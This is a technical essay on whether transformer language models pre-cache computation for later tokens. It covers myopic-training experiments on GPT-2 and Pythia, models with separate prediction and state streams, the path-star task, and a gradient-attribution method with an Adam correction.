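Wu and colleagues suggest that the myopic network never learned to use the filler positions, and that the longer input made it harder for attention to find the digits that matter. If so, the normal network faced the same difficulty but still did better, so its computation at the extra positions must have more than compensated. The answers also contain more zeros with the longer padding, but these come after all the real digits, so they can't help the network predict those digits.

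I think this is the best evidence for pre-caching outside the sine task, although it is based only on accuracy. Probing the filler positions for partial products, or disrupting them to see whether the answer changes, would show what the network computes there.

Wu and colleagues also suggest that this weakness could be useful. If a model can't use filler tokens for computation, and everything it computes at a position helps predict the next token, its behaviour may be easier to interpret and perhaps safer, though circuit sharing would limit that benefit.

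### GPT-2 on ordinary text

For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a dataset built around web search questions. They cut every passage to 64 tokens and went through the data once.

| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Local myopic | 3.26 |
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No context | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the normal model gave the true next token about 13% more probability than the myopic model did (geometric mean over tokens). Wu and colleagues compare both models with the network that had no access to earlier positions. Context lowers the loss by 2.05 with normal training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so the myopic model keeps 94% of the benefit. They conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

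The 94% overstates the support for the breadcrumbs hypothesis, though. Much of the benefit of context comes from knowing what the earlier words were, and a myopic model can read those from the token vectors at the bottom of the network, which requires neither pre-caching nor breadcrumbs. A fairer baseline would be a network that can look up the earlier tokens but none of the results computed from them. Its loss would presumably be well below 5.33, so the 0.12 gap would be a larger share of the remaining benefit.

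We can also judge whether the myopia gap of 0.12 is small by comparing it with the improvement from a larger model. When Monea and colleagues trained standard transformers on educational web text, going from 131 million to 379 million parameters lowered the loss from 2.858 to 2.648, a difference of 0.21. The comparison is rough because their data and training length were different, but it suggests that the myopia gap is more than half the improvement from nearly tripling the model's size.

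Even with the frozen normal model doing all the preparation, the local myopic network improved the loss by only 0.02. The normal model therefore seems to lose very little immediate accuracy by preparing for later tokens, so two large effects aren't cancelling out.

The 0.02 could be too low or too high. The second network might have improved further with more training, which would make the true bonus larger. But it had good information about earlier positions from its first training step, while the normal model had to learn to produce that information. Some of the 0.02 may come from this head start.

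A small bonus and a larger gap fit the spare capacity case from the previous section, where a position can prepare for later ones with almost no harm to its own prediction. Wu and colleagues treat the result as evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis because they were looking for a significant trade-off between present and future predictions. If pre-caching is defined more broadly, as any computation that later losses produced, the gap of 0.12 is more naturally evidence that some pre-caching occurs.

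The losses at each position support this. Wu and colleagues ran both models on a 100,000-token sample of PG-19, a collection of old books, and averaged the loss at each of the 64 positions. The myopic model was slightly better at the beginning of the window but fell behind as the preceding text grew longer. Over the whole sample, the normal model's loss was 4.67 and the myopic model's was 4.77. Both are higher than on MS MARCO, as expected for models trained only on web passages.

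Early positions have few previous tokens to use and many later ones to prepare for, so they gain the most from ignoring the future, and predictions at later positions get worse as a result. The two-position network showed the same pattern. Because the gap varies with position, its average depends on the length of the text. If the gap keeps growing, the average over several thousand tokens would be larger than 0.12, but it might equally level off after a paragraph or so. The experiment can't show which happens, because its window of 64 tokens is only a few sentences.

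The training was also short. The dataset has about 294 million tokens, or 2.4 per parameter, while Monea and colleagues trained a model of similar size on 20 billion. More training might narrow the gap if myopic models learn more slowly. It might also widen the gap, because a model probably learns features that help with the next token before it learns to prepare for more distant ones.

Wu and colleagues compared only the losses of these language models. They didn't probe the myopic GPT-2 for future tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the look-ahead that Pal and colleagues found in GPT-J would remain after myopic training. A myopic model with a slightly higher loss could have much less look-ahead than an ordinary model, or nearly as much.

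### Larger models

Wu and colleagues tested how the gap changes with size using eight models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained each model normally and myopically on the same ten million 64-token sequences from the Pile, again in a single pass. The myopia gap grew with the number of parameters from the 70-million-parameter model upwards, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion.

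Wu and colleagues started from the published Pythia checkpoints rather than from random weights, as with the GPT-2 models, because ten million short sequences are far too few to train a large model from scratch. Those checkpoints had gone through normal training, so every "myopic" Pythia model began with whatever pre-cached features its checkpoint contained.

Myopic training stops rewarding features for helping later positions, but it doesn't actively remove them. They fade only if they interfere with the immediate prediction or if other weight changes happen to damage them. A model that keeps some of these features will have a lower loss than a truly myopic one, so the measured gap could be too small.

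It could also be too large, because the normal run continues with the checkpoint's original objective while the myopic run has to adjust to a new one. If myopic training breaks an old feature before the model has learned a substitute, the loss will be higher than that of a model trained myopically from the start. The Pythia experiment therefore comes closer to measuring how much a finished model gets worse when later losses stop maintaining its features. This is still relevant to pre-caching, since a model built entirely from breadcrumbs should hardly get worse.

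The training settings also changed with size, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

| Pythia model | Learning rate | Sequences per update | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M, 31M | 0.0004 | 512 | 19,500 |
| 70M, 160M | 0.00012 | 512 | 19,500 |
| 410M | 0.00012 | 256 | 39,000 |
| 1B, 1.4B | 0.00012 | 128 | 78,000 |
| 2.8B | 0.00008 | 64 | 156,000 |

The number of updates is ten million sequences divided by the batch size. The largest model received eight times as many updates as the 70M model, so myopic training had more steps in which to degrade what the checkpoint had learned. Some of the growth in the gap may come from these extra updates rather than from model size. They can't explain all of it, because the gap also grew from 70M to 160M and from 1B to 1.4B, and the settings were identical within each pair.

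There are good reasons to expect size to have a real effect, since a larger model has more capacity to spare on easy tokens and more layers in which later positions can use results from earlier ones. But extrapolating from 2.8 billion parameters to today's much larger models would be guesswork, particularly because those models work with texts thousands of times longer than 64 tokens.

### Later experiments

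Wu and colleagues published these results in 2024. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the Pythia experiment or a myopic training run on a larger language model. Rofin and colleagues have since used myopic training, but on small transformers and mainly to find out where particular features come from.

Monea and colleagues come closer in scale, training models of up to 1.68 billion parameters from scratch on texts of 4,096 tokens. But their models use separate streams of computation for prediction and preparation, and later losses still train the stream that carries information forward. Their results are relevant to whether the two tasks compete, but they don't measure the myopia gap.

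*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) blocks gradients between groups of layers instead of between positions. Each group has its own training loss and receives no gradient from the groups above it. In models with 125 million parameters, one version of this method raised the loss by 0.046 with two groups and by 0.132 with four. The lowest group alone came close to the loss of the full stack, and it did little to prepare features for the groups above.

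With four groups, the penalty for isolation fell slightly when the models grew to 400 million parameters, from 0.132 to 0.112 in the same version. Wu and colleagues found that the penalty for isolating positions rose with scale. The two results are compatible because a group of layers trained without gradient from the layers above it can still learn to compute information that later positions use. But the penalty for blocking a gradient doesn't necessarily rise with scale, so the trend in Pythia needs a test with models trained myopically from the start.

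## What preparing for later tokens costs, and where training fails to teach it

When a position has limited capacity, preparing for later tokens can make its own prediction worse. This effect looked small in the GPT-2 experiment, where a network that didn't have to prepare for later positions improved the loss by only 0.02, but the experiment used one small model and short texts. Further evidence comes from the gradients of a larger model and from an architecture that predicts the next token and prepares for later ones in different places.

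### Gradient norms and angles in Pythia-410M

Wu and colleagues used published checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model to compare the two parts of the training signal over the course of training. They computed the myopic gradient (the diagonal part) and subtracted it from the total to get the future gradient (the off-diagonal part). They then measured the norm (length) of each and the cosine of the angle between them.

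To see what the cosine means, suppose that a training step of size η follows only the myopic gradient. For a small step, the total loss changes by about

$$\Delta L\approx-\eta\,\big(\lVert g_{\text{now}}\rVert^2+\lVert g_{\text{now}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{future}}\rVert\cos\varphi\big)$$

The first term is the improvement in each prediction if earlier positions keep supplying the same states. The second is the effect of the step on those states. If the cosine is positive, learning to predict the next token also makes the states more useful to later positions, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis implies. If it is zero, the step neither helps nor harms later positions through the states they read. If it is negative, the step makes those states less useful to later positions, so predicting the next token and preparing for later ones call for conflicting changes to the weights.

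But a negative cosine late in training is weak evidence of a harmful conflict. At any minimum of the total loss, the two gradients sum to zero, so they point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. This happened in the two-position network, even though its myopia gap was only 0.001. A cosine near zero also needs careful interpretation, because two random directions in 410 million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00005 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.01 could therefore be far from chance and still mean that the gradients have little in common.

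Wu and colleagues plot the cosine but comment only on the norms. The myopic gradient was consistently larger than the future gradient, so they conclude that the immediate prediction dominates training.

But a gradient norm measures the size of a push at one moment, not how much each source contributed over the whole of training. Suppose the immediate loss pushes a weight by +10 on one batch and −10 on the next, while later losses push it by +1 every time. After 1,000 batches, the immediate loss has produced no net change and the later losses have moved the weight by 1,000, although the myopic norm was ten times larger throughout. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also rescales the gradient for each weight, so a larger gradient needn't produce a larger update.

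The split also favours the myopic side, because the myopic gradient includes learning what to look up at earlier positions. A single norm over all the weights could hide a feature that the model learns only because of later losses, such as $\sin(10x)$ in the artificial task.

### Giving prediction its own stream

If predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete for space, a model should improve when each job has its own space. Monea and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with a modified transformer. They inserted the same learned prediction token after every input token. "The capital of" therefore takes up six positions instead of three, and the model predicts "France" at the last one, the prediction token after "of".

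The input positions form the state stream. All later positions can attend to them, so losses at later positions train them to carry useful information. The prediction positions form the other stream, and later positions can attend to them only within a window of 64 tokens. Both streams use the same weights, so the number of parameters barely changes.

The separation is incomplete. The immediate loss still trains the state stream, because a prediction token has to read the input token beside it. Inside the window, later losses also train the prediction stream.

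The extra positions nearly double the computation in the larger models, and the added computation alone could improve a model. Monea and colleagues therefore trained two more variants with the same inserted tokens. In the "delayed state" variant, which uses exactly as much computation as the separated model, the prediction positions also hold the long-term state, so one stream again does both jobs. The "double memory" variant keeps both kinds of position available for the whole text. It uses twice the memory and about 2.5 times the computation of a standard transformer.

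They trained all four designs on 20 billion tokens of educational web text and measured the loss on held-out text.

| Parameters | Standard | Delayed state | Double memory | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53M | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.073 | 3.065 |
| 131M | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379M | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.610 | 2.591 |
| 831M | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.495 | 2.470 |
| 1.68B | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.411 | 2.390 |

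The separated model did best at every size, and its lead over the standard transformer grew from 0.042 to 0.068. It scored 2.3 to 3.1 percentage points higher on average across five standard benchmarks. At 1.68 billion parameters, it matched the loss of a standard model trained on 47 billion tokens after training on 2.6 times fewer.

Most of this gain can't be attributed to competition between the jobs. The delayed state model has the extra computation without the separation, and at the largest size it gains 0.048 of the 0.068. Separation adds the other 0.020. Its contribution stays between 0.019 and 0.021 at all five sizes, so the growth in the total gain comes from the extra computation. Monea and colleagues conclude that separation matters more than extra computation, but on this measure it matters less at all of the larger sizes.

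The 0.02 difference is probably not noise. Most of the results come from single training runs, but Monea and colleagues repeated the 131-million-parameter comparison with three random seeds and half the data, and the separated model led the delayed state model by 0.015 (p = 0.002). Its lead was larger on four other collections of text, averaging 0.095 at the largest model size, though well over half of that came from one of them, a collection of books.

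The result changes again under a fixed computation budget, because a standard transformer can use the computation it saves for more parameters or more text. At the smallest budget, the best standard model led by 0.045. The separated design caught up at about 2 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and led by 0.020 at the largest budget.

Even the 0.02 may have another cause. In the delayed state model, every position that holds long-term state begins as the same inserted token. It has to get the word from its neighbour through attention, so distant positions can't access the word in the first layer. In the separated model, the long-term state begins with the word itself. Another variant also separates the jobs but reverses the roles, predicting at the input positions and keeping the long-term state at the inserted ones. It did worse than the original design at every window size tested, and much worse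 when the window was small. Where the state is stored evidently matters, as well as whether it shares a stream with prediction.

The double memory model is better evidence for competition. It could read everything the separated model could, plus all the earlier prediction positions, but its loss was still higher. One explanation is that the prediction positions were also trained to reduce later losses, which made them worse at predicting. Another is that the additional positions made it harder for attention to select the relevant information.

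Monea and colleagues also measured how strongly the loss *k* tokens ahead trains each stream, relative to the immediate loss. The state stream received more of this future signal than a standard transformer did at every distance, and the prediction stream received less. This confirms that the design directs the training signals as intended, but it would do so even if the jobs had not competed. Limiting each model's long-term memory to 64 tokens hurt the separated model 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as the delayed state model, so the separated model had learned to rely more on distant states.

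Together with the small local bonus in GPT-2, these results suggest that preparing for later tokens makes models of up to 1.7 billion parameters slightly worse at predicting the next token.

### When the answer makes later tokens easy

A model can also fail to look ahead because training never teaches it to. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows this with the path-star task, which uses a graph with several arms of equal length extending from a central node. The model sees the graph's connections in random order, then the centre and the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between them.

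Here is a small example with two arms:

- Connections: 9→4, 5→8, 2→7, 5→3, 8→2, 3→9
- Start: 5
- Goal: 4
- Answer: 5, 3, 9, 4

An easy way to solve it is to trace the route backwards from 4. The only connection into 4 comes from 9, and the only connection into 9 comes from 3, so the path must start by going from 5 to 3 rather than to 8.

During training, however, the model sees the correct earlier tokens whenever it predicts the next one, a practice known as teacher forcing.

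| Token to predict | Answer so far | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | Trace the route back from 4 |
| 9 | 5, 3 | Find the connection that starts at 3 |
| 4 | 5, 3, 9 | Find the connection that starts at 9 |

The model needs to work out the route only to choose the first node. The rest of the path is then trivial, so *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) uses a version of the task in which the model predicts only that node.

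Working out the route at 5 would help the model predict the next token, so it wouldn't count as pre-caching in the strict sense. The losses on 9 and 4 could have helped the model learn to do this, one backward step at a time, but it soon learns to look up the next connection instead. If it then gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that token's score has a size of only 0.01. The off-diagonal path from the later losses back to 5 still exists, but it carries almost no signal.

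Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, it can learn the backward search only from the loss on the first choice. If any step of that search is wrong, the result is usually wrong, so a partly correct method does not reduce the loss. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that far fewer tries are needed if the model is already inclined to repeat the same operation at every step, which is all this task requires.

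Their experiments trained on 200,000 graphs and tested on graphs of the same shape with different labels. These are the accuracies, in percent, for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model with 36 layers. Path length includes the central node.

| Arms | Path length | Standard training | First choice only | Answer hidden | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
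| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With standard training, the model did about as well as picking an arm at random. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node, the model followed that arm to the end almost every time, except on graphs with 20 arms, where training was difficult. A small transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, a recurrent network, failed the same way, so the problem isn't specific to attention.

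Training on the first choice alone didn't help either, so the first choice is hard to learn even without the cheat getting in the way. The model lacks the training signal from later tokens that would help it learn that choice.

Reversing the answer removes the difficulty, because each token then follows from a single lookup. A model could get the same benefit by writing out the route backwards before answering, so the failure is in learning to work out the route internally before the first token.

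In the "answer hidden" condition, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer tokens in the input with identical dummy tokens. The model could no longer use the cheat and had to predict every node from the graph alone. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if it worked backwards.

This result is striking because the position that predicts the first node has to work out the whole route itself, since the causal mask prevents it from reading later positions. Circuit sharing may make this learnable, because the first position can use a method that training develops for a later node. The losses at later positions could also have trained the earlier states through attention, and the accuracies don't distinguish between these explanations.

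Hiding the answer does not reliably fix the problem. GPT-2 Large still failed completely on the longest paths and on graphs with 20 arms, the small transformer succeeded only on the simplest graphs, and Mamba never succeeded. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes this inconsistency.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that training fails in a similar way on stories, where a writer has to settle on a twist before setting it up, but they didn't test this and say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. The path-star task is an extreme case because every token after one hard choice is trivial to predict. In most prose, a later word remains uncertain even when the model has seen all the words before it, so preparing for it earlier can still lower the loss.

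### Changing the training objective

Later work largely supports the view that the training objective causes the failure. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), next-token training fails to teach the task even with enough data, but a transformer can learn it with a simple objective that covers several tokens. In the small example, such an objective might train the model to predict 9 while it is still at 5. The model can't look up the connection from 3 at that point, because it hasn't seen 3 yet.

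The choice of training objective still matters. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compares ordinary training, multi-token prediction and training to predict the order of upcoming tokens. On graphs with five arms and a path length of five, only the model trained on token order reached perfect accuracy. Multi-token prediction failed there even with four prediction heads, each of which predicts a token at a different distance.

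Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens in any order, can also solve the task. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), a next-token model stayed near 20% accuracy on five-armed graphs, while several diffusion models came close to 100%. But diffusion training was unstable. The paper attributes this to hiding tokens at random, which trains the model on every possible order, although only filling in the path backwards from the goal gives it a dependable signal.

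## Splitting the gradient for one feature into direct, pre-cached and shared parts

In March 2026, Rofin and colleagues published a method for finding where an individual feature came from, which the myopia gap can't show. The method divides every training step into three parts, by the route the training signal took to the weights, and estimates how far each part moved the feature towards its final value. *On the Emergence of "Useless" Features in Next Token Predictors*, an earlier version by Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, already distinguished three mechanisms of feature development.

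### Subtracting with a stop-gradient

Choose a layer *k* and a position *i*, and call the residual stream there *r*. It might be the state at "France" after layer 10. Now run the model twice on the same text. The first run is ordinary. The second has a stop-gradient on *r*, so no training signal can pass back through it. Write $L_j$ for the loss at position *j* in the ordinary run and $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ for the same loss in the run with the stop-gradient. The three components are

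$$G_{\text{direct}}=\nabla_\theta L_i-\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{sg}}$$

$$G_{\text{pre-cached}}=\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\nabla_\theta L_j-\nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}}\big)$$

$$G_{\text{shared}}=\sum_{j}\nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}}$$

Each subtraction removes the gradient that would have reached the weights without *r*, leaving only the part that passed through *r*. The direct component passes through *r* from the prediction at the same position, the pre-cached component passes through *r* from the predictions at other positions, and the shared component doesn't pass through *r*.

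The proof that they add up to the full gradient is short. Every term $\nabla_\theta L_j^{\text{sg}}$ appears once with a plus sign, in the shared component, and once with a minus sign, in the direct component if *j* = *i* and in the pre-cached component otherwise. These terms cancel, which leaves

$$G_{\text{direct}}+G_{\text{pre-cached}}+G_{\text{shared}}=\sum_j\nabla_\theta L_j=\nabla_\theta L$$

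The identity holds for any network and any choice of *r*, trained or untrained, so it makes no claim about how models learn.

The sum in the pre-cached component includes positions before *i*, but they contribute nothing. Because of the causal mask, the loss at an earlier position doesn't depend on *r*, so blocking the signal at *r* leaves that loss's gradient unchanged and the difference is zero. So only losses at later positions contribute to the pre-cached component.

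In the two-position network from the section on definitions, position 1 outputs *r* = *t* and position 2 outputs 2*t* + *r*, where *t* is the weight and *r* is the feature. At *t* = 1, the outputs are too high by 1 and 2. The loss at position 1 depends on *t* only through *r*, so its gradient is 1 without the stop-gradient on *r* and 0 with it. The gradient of the loss at position 2 is 2 × 3 = 6 without the stop-gradient and 2 × 2 = 4 with it, because only the 2*t* term then contributes to the gradient. The direct component is therefore 1, the pre-cached component is 6 − 4 = 2, and the shared component is 0 + 4 = 4. They add up to 7, the full gradient.

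### Why this differs from the diagonal and off-diagonal split

In that calculation, the pre-cached component equals the off-diagonal gradient only because the network is so small and *r* is at position 1. If *r* is the output of position 2 instead, the whole gradient of the loss at position 2 passes through it. The direct component is then 6, the pre-cached component is 0, and the shared component is 1. The total is still 7 and the off-diagonal gradient is still 2, but that 2 is now part of the direct component.

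Wu and colleagues split the gradient by which position's loss trained which position's weights, which gives a single split for the whole network. Rofin and colleagues split it by whether the signal went through one particular state, so the result depends on that state's layer and position. The table shows some paths in "The capital of France is, everyone agrees, Paris" when *r* is the state at "France" after layer 10.

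| Prediction that supplies the loss | Weights that receive the signal | Route | Grid | Component at *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | Layer 8 at "France" | Through *r* | Diagonal | Direct |
| "is" | Layer 8 at "capital" | Through *r*, then attention in layer 9 | Off-diagonal | Direct |
| "is" | Layer 15 at "France" | Above *r* | Diagonal | Shared |
| "Paris" | Layer 8 at "France" | Attention in layer 20, then *r* | Off-diagonal | Pre-cached |
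| "Paris" | Layer 8 at "France" | Attention in layer 9, bypassing *r* | Off-diagonal | Shared |
| "Paris" | Layer 8 at "everyone" | Attention in layer 20 | Off-diagonal | Shared |

When the model learns to fetch information from "capital" to predict "is" at "France", the weights at "capital" are trained to help a prediction at a later position. This would be pre-caching at "capital", but it counts as direct at "France" because the signal starts from the prediction at "France" and passes through *r*.

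The fifth row matters more for interpreting results. An attention head in layer 9 reads the state at "France" as layer 8 left it, so it can train layer 8 at "France" to prepare for "Paris" without the training signal passing through the state after layer 10. If the resulting feature stays in the residual stream up to layer 10, a probe will find it there, and the attribution for layer 10 will assign part of its origin to the shared component, even though this is pre-caching at "France". Comparing neighbouring layers would help catch such cases.

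The shared component is a remainder, and it is usually large. In a text of 64 tokens, it contains nearly everything that the other 63 positions contribute to the weights. In the sine task, for example, the network computes $\sin(10x_n)$ at every position only because doing so reduces later losses. But when measuring at position 20, only the gradient from later losses that passes through the state at position 20 counts as pre-cached. The equivalent gradient through any other position counts as shared. A feature that exists entirely because of pre-caching could therefore look mostly shared at every position. A large shared influence shows that the same weights learned the feature largely through other routes, but not whether those routes were direct or pre-cached.

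### NTP-useless features and circuit sharing

Rofin and colleagues designed the split to explain why models learn NTP-useless features. They informally define a feature as NTP-useless if some optimal next-token predictor doesn't compute it. Read literally, this definition is very broad, because a table listing the correct probabilities for every possible context would be an optimal predictor and would compute hardly anything. A model might complete "7 × 8 + 1 =" by first working out 56, but 56 would be NTP-useless even if the model relies on it to predict 57, because another model could reach 57 in some other way.

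In practice, the definition can be applied by checking whether changing the property would change the correct probabilities for the next token. Rofin and colleagues apply this test to the board game Othello, counting a square as useful if flipping its piece would change which moves are legal next. The plural in "The keys to the cabinet are" passes the test at "keys", while the name of the capital in the example sentence fails it at "France".

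A feature's usefulness for next-token prediction depends on the task and the context, while the three gradient components depend on the training run. If a feature is NTP-useless, the direct component does not consistently push the model to learn it, which leaves pre-caching and circuit sharing as explanations. Usefulness also varies by position, so the same feature can be NTP-useless at one token and essential at the next.

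Circuit sharing can arise, for example, if the training data includes lists in which each capital follows its country, such as "Spain Madrid France Paris". The next-token loss on these lists trains the weights to retrieve "Paris" at "France". The same weights process ordinary sentences, so they may retrieve "Paris" at "France" there too, unless the model learns to tell the two kinds of text apart. The model may then use "Paris" at a later word, such as "is", even though the loss at that later word wasn't needed to train the retrieval.

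The components sort signals by position number, though, and a training batch mixes many texts. If the list also has "France" at position 4, the list's contribution counts as direct at position 4, even for a sentence in which the capital is no use there. Only transfer from other position numbers counts as shared. In the Othello work, Rofin and colleagues measure progress separately for boards where a square is useful and boards where it is useless. This shows whether the direct signal helps in both cases, but a feature learned from boards where the square is useful can still transfer to boards where it is useless at the same move number.

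### Feature mismatch and influence

A component is a list of numbers as long as the list of weights, and its size says little about any one feature. Rofin and colleagues connect the two by asking how far a model in the middle of training is from the finished one. Let *w* be the direction of the feature, $r_\theta(x)$ the state on text *x* in the current model, and $r_{\theta^*}(x)$ the state at the same layer and position in the finished model. The feature mismatch is

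$$R(x\mid\theta)=\tfrac12\big(\langle w,r_\theta(x)\rangle-\langle w,r_{\theta^*}(x)\rangle\big)^2$$

It is half the squared difference between the feature's current and final values, so it is zero at the end of training.

The influence of a component *G* is the rate at which the mismatch changes as the weights move in the direction of *G*. By the chain rule, this is an inner product of two gradients:

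$$I(G)=\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}R(x\mid\theta+\varepsilon G)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=\big\langle\nabla_\theta R(x\mid\theta),\,G\big\rangle$$

One gradient points in the direction that increases the mismatch fastest, and the other in the direction that increases the relevant losses fastest. If they point in mostly the same direction, lowering those losses also brings the feature closer to its final value.

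The sign needs care, because *G* is a gradient and training moves against it. With plain gradient descent, a step of size η subtracts η times all three components from the weights, and the mismatch changes by approximately

$$\Delta R\approx-\eta\,\big(I_{\text{direct}}+I_{\text{pre-cached}}+I_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

So a positive influence means that the step narrows the mismatch. A negative one means that the component pushes the feature away from where it ends up. Adding up all the steps gives the total mismatch at the start of training, since none is left at the end:

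$$R(x\mid\theta_0)\approx\eta\sum_{\text{steps}}\big(I_{\text{direct}}+I_{\text{pre-cached}}+I_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

The influences are worth summing because they add up to the feature's overall change, apart from approximation error, and each component accounts for a share of it. A share can be negative, and a share close to zero may be the sum of large positive and negative influences that cancel.

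Ordinary training of the two-position network ends at *t* = 0.3. If the feature is the output of position 1, then at *t* = 1 it is 0.7 above its final value. The mismatch is half the square of that difference, or 0.245, and its gradient with respect to the feature is 0.7. Multiplying this gradient by the direct, pre-cached and shared components gives their influences.

| Component | Gradient at *t* = 1 | Influence at *t* = 1 |
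|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0.7 |
| Pre-cached | 2 | 1.4 |
| Shared | 4 | 2.8 |

With a single weight, the influences are always in the same ratio as the gradients. In a network with millions of weights, most of a component can fall on weights that don't affect the feature, and that part adds nothing to the inner product. A component with a large norm can therefore have no influence.

For the direct and pre-cached components, the formula can be taken one step further. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of *r* with respect to the weights, with one row for each coordinate of *r*, and let Δ be the difference between the feature's current and final values. For a single text,

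$$I_{\text{direct}}=\Delta\,w^{\top}JJ^{\top}\,\nabla_r L_i,\qquad I_{\text{pre-cached}}=\Delta\,w^{\top}JJ^{\top}\,\nabla_r\sum_{j>i}L_j$$

The two expressions differ only in the last factor, which is how each set of losses would change if *r* changed. The matrix $JJ^\top$ describes which changes to *r* the weights can easily produce together. If the weights could move every coordinate of *r* independently and equally easily, $JJ^\top$ would be a multiple of the identity, and the influence would depend only on the slope of the loss along *w*. In a real network, a loss that is flat along *w* can still build the feature, because changing the weights to improve something else in *r* also moves *r* along *w*. So the pre-cached influence on a feature may include side effects from later losses that don't depend on it.

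### The procedure

The definition of mismatch depends on the finished model, which doesn't exist during training, so Rofin and colleagues train the same model twice.

1. Train the model normally and save the result.
2. Using held-out texts, fit a linear probe for each property at each layer and position of interest. The probe's weights give the direction *w*.
3. Start again from the same initial weights, with the same random seed and the same order of data, so that training follows the same course as before.
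4. At every step of this second run, compute the three components, the gradient of the mismatch for each probe, and the inner products between them. Then update the weights as usual.
5. Add up each component's influence over all steps. Rofin and colleagues call the results integrated influences.

They treat every probe as a regression, so the value along *w* is meant to track the value of the property itself, and they judge probes by the correlation between predicted and true values. Doubling the length of *w* makes the influences four times as large for all three components, so the components for one feature can still be compared with each other. The raw influences of two different features can be compared only if their probes are on a common scale.

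In principle, one training run would be enough if it stored all the gradient components for later use, but this would take an impractical amount of storage. The Othello model, for example, has six layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, which makes about 4.7 million weights, and it trains for 5,000 steps. At four bytes per number, storing three components for every step would take roughly 280 gigabytes for each layer and position studied.

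### The correction for Adam

The accounting so far assumes plain gradient descent, where the step is proportional to the gradient and so splits into the same three parts. Rofin and colleagues train with Adam, whose step doesn't have this property. Adam keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients, called the momentum, and a running average of their squares. It divides the momentum by the square root of the second average.

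Because of the division, steps computed separately for each component don't add up to the step for the full gradient. On its first step, Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate η, whatever the gradient's size. In the two-position network, the full gradient is 7, and *t* would fall by about η. If each component had its own copy of Adam, the gradients of 1, 2 and 4 would each produce a step of about η, and together they would move *t* three times as far.

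Rofin and colleagues make two adjustments. They keep a separate momentum for each component, updated by the same rule:

$$m_s^{(c)}=\beta_1\,m_{s-1}^{(c)}+(1-\beta_1)\,G_c$$

where *s* counts the training steps and β₁ sets how quickly older gradients fade. Because the rule only adds and rescales, the three momenta always sum to Adam's ordinary momentum. Then they divide all three by the same number, computed from the full gradient:

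$$\text{step}_c=-\alpha\,\frac{m_s^{(c)}}{1-\beta_1^{\,s}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\hat v_s}+\epsilon}$$

where $\hat v_s$ is Adam's usual average of squared gradients and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator $1-\beta_1^{\,s}$ corrects for the momentum starting at zero. The three steps now add up exactly to the step that Adam takes. On the first step in the two-position network, the direct, pre-cached and shared components receive 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 of the movement.

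The corrected quantity is the step, including its minus sign, while the original definition of influence used the gradient, which points the opposite way. If one puts the step into the inner product as written, a component that narrows the mismatch gets a negative influence. Yet throughout their results, Rofin and colleagues interpret positive values as helping a feature to develop, which is right for the gradient but not for the step. To match that reading, one has to either drop the minus sign from the corrected quantity or reverse the sign of the inner product. The sign reversal affects all three components alike, so it doesn't change their relative sizes, but anyone who implements the method from the formulas alone would get every result with the wrong sign.

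The corrected attribution also addresses a weakness of the gradient norms discussed earlier. In the example where the immediate loss's gradient alternates between +10 and −10 and the later losses' gradient is always +1, Adam divides both by about 10. The immediate loss's updates largely cancel, while the later losses keep moving the weight in the same direction by about a tenth of the learning rate per step. If a feature's final value depends on this weight, almost all the integrated influence is attributed to the later losses.

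### Errors in the accounting

The formula for the change in mismatch is a first-order approximation, which treats the mismatch as a straight line over each step even though it is curved. In the two-position network, a single step of size 0.1 takes *t* from 1 to exactly 0.3 and removes the entire mismatch of 0.245, but the influences predict a drop of 0.49, twice the actual one. With a step size of 0.01, the influences sum to 0.258 over the whole of training, which is only 5% too high. To check the error in a real network, one can compare the summed influences with the actual mismatch at the start.

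The choice of texts also introduces error. The sum is exact in the limit only if the mismatch is computed on the same texts throughout, but Rofin and colleagues compute it on the current training batch. A gradient step probably helps more on the texts that produced it than on new ones, so the influences may somewhat overstate the progress. Adam's momentum weakens this effect, because with the usual β₁ = 0.9 the current batch supplies only about a tenth of the momentum once training is under way.

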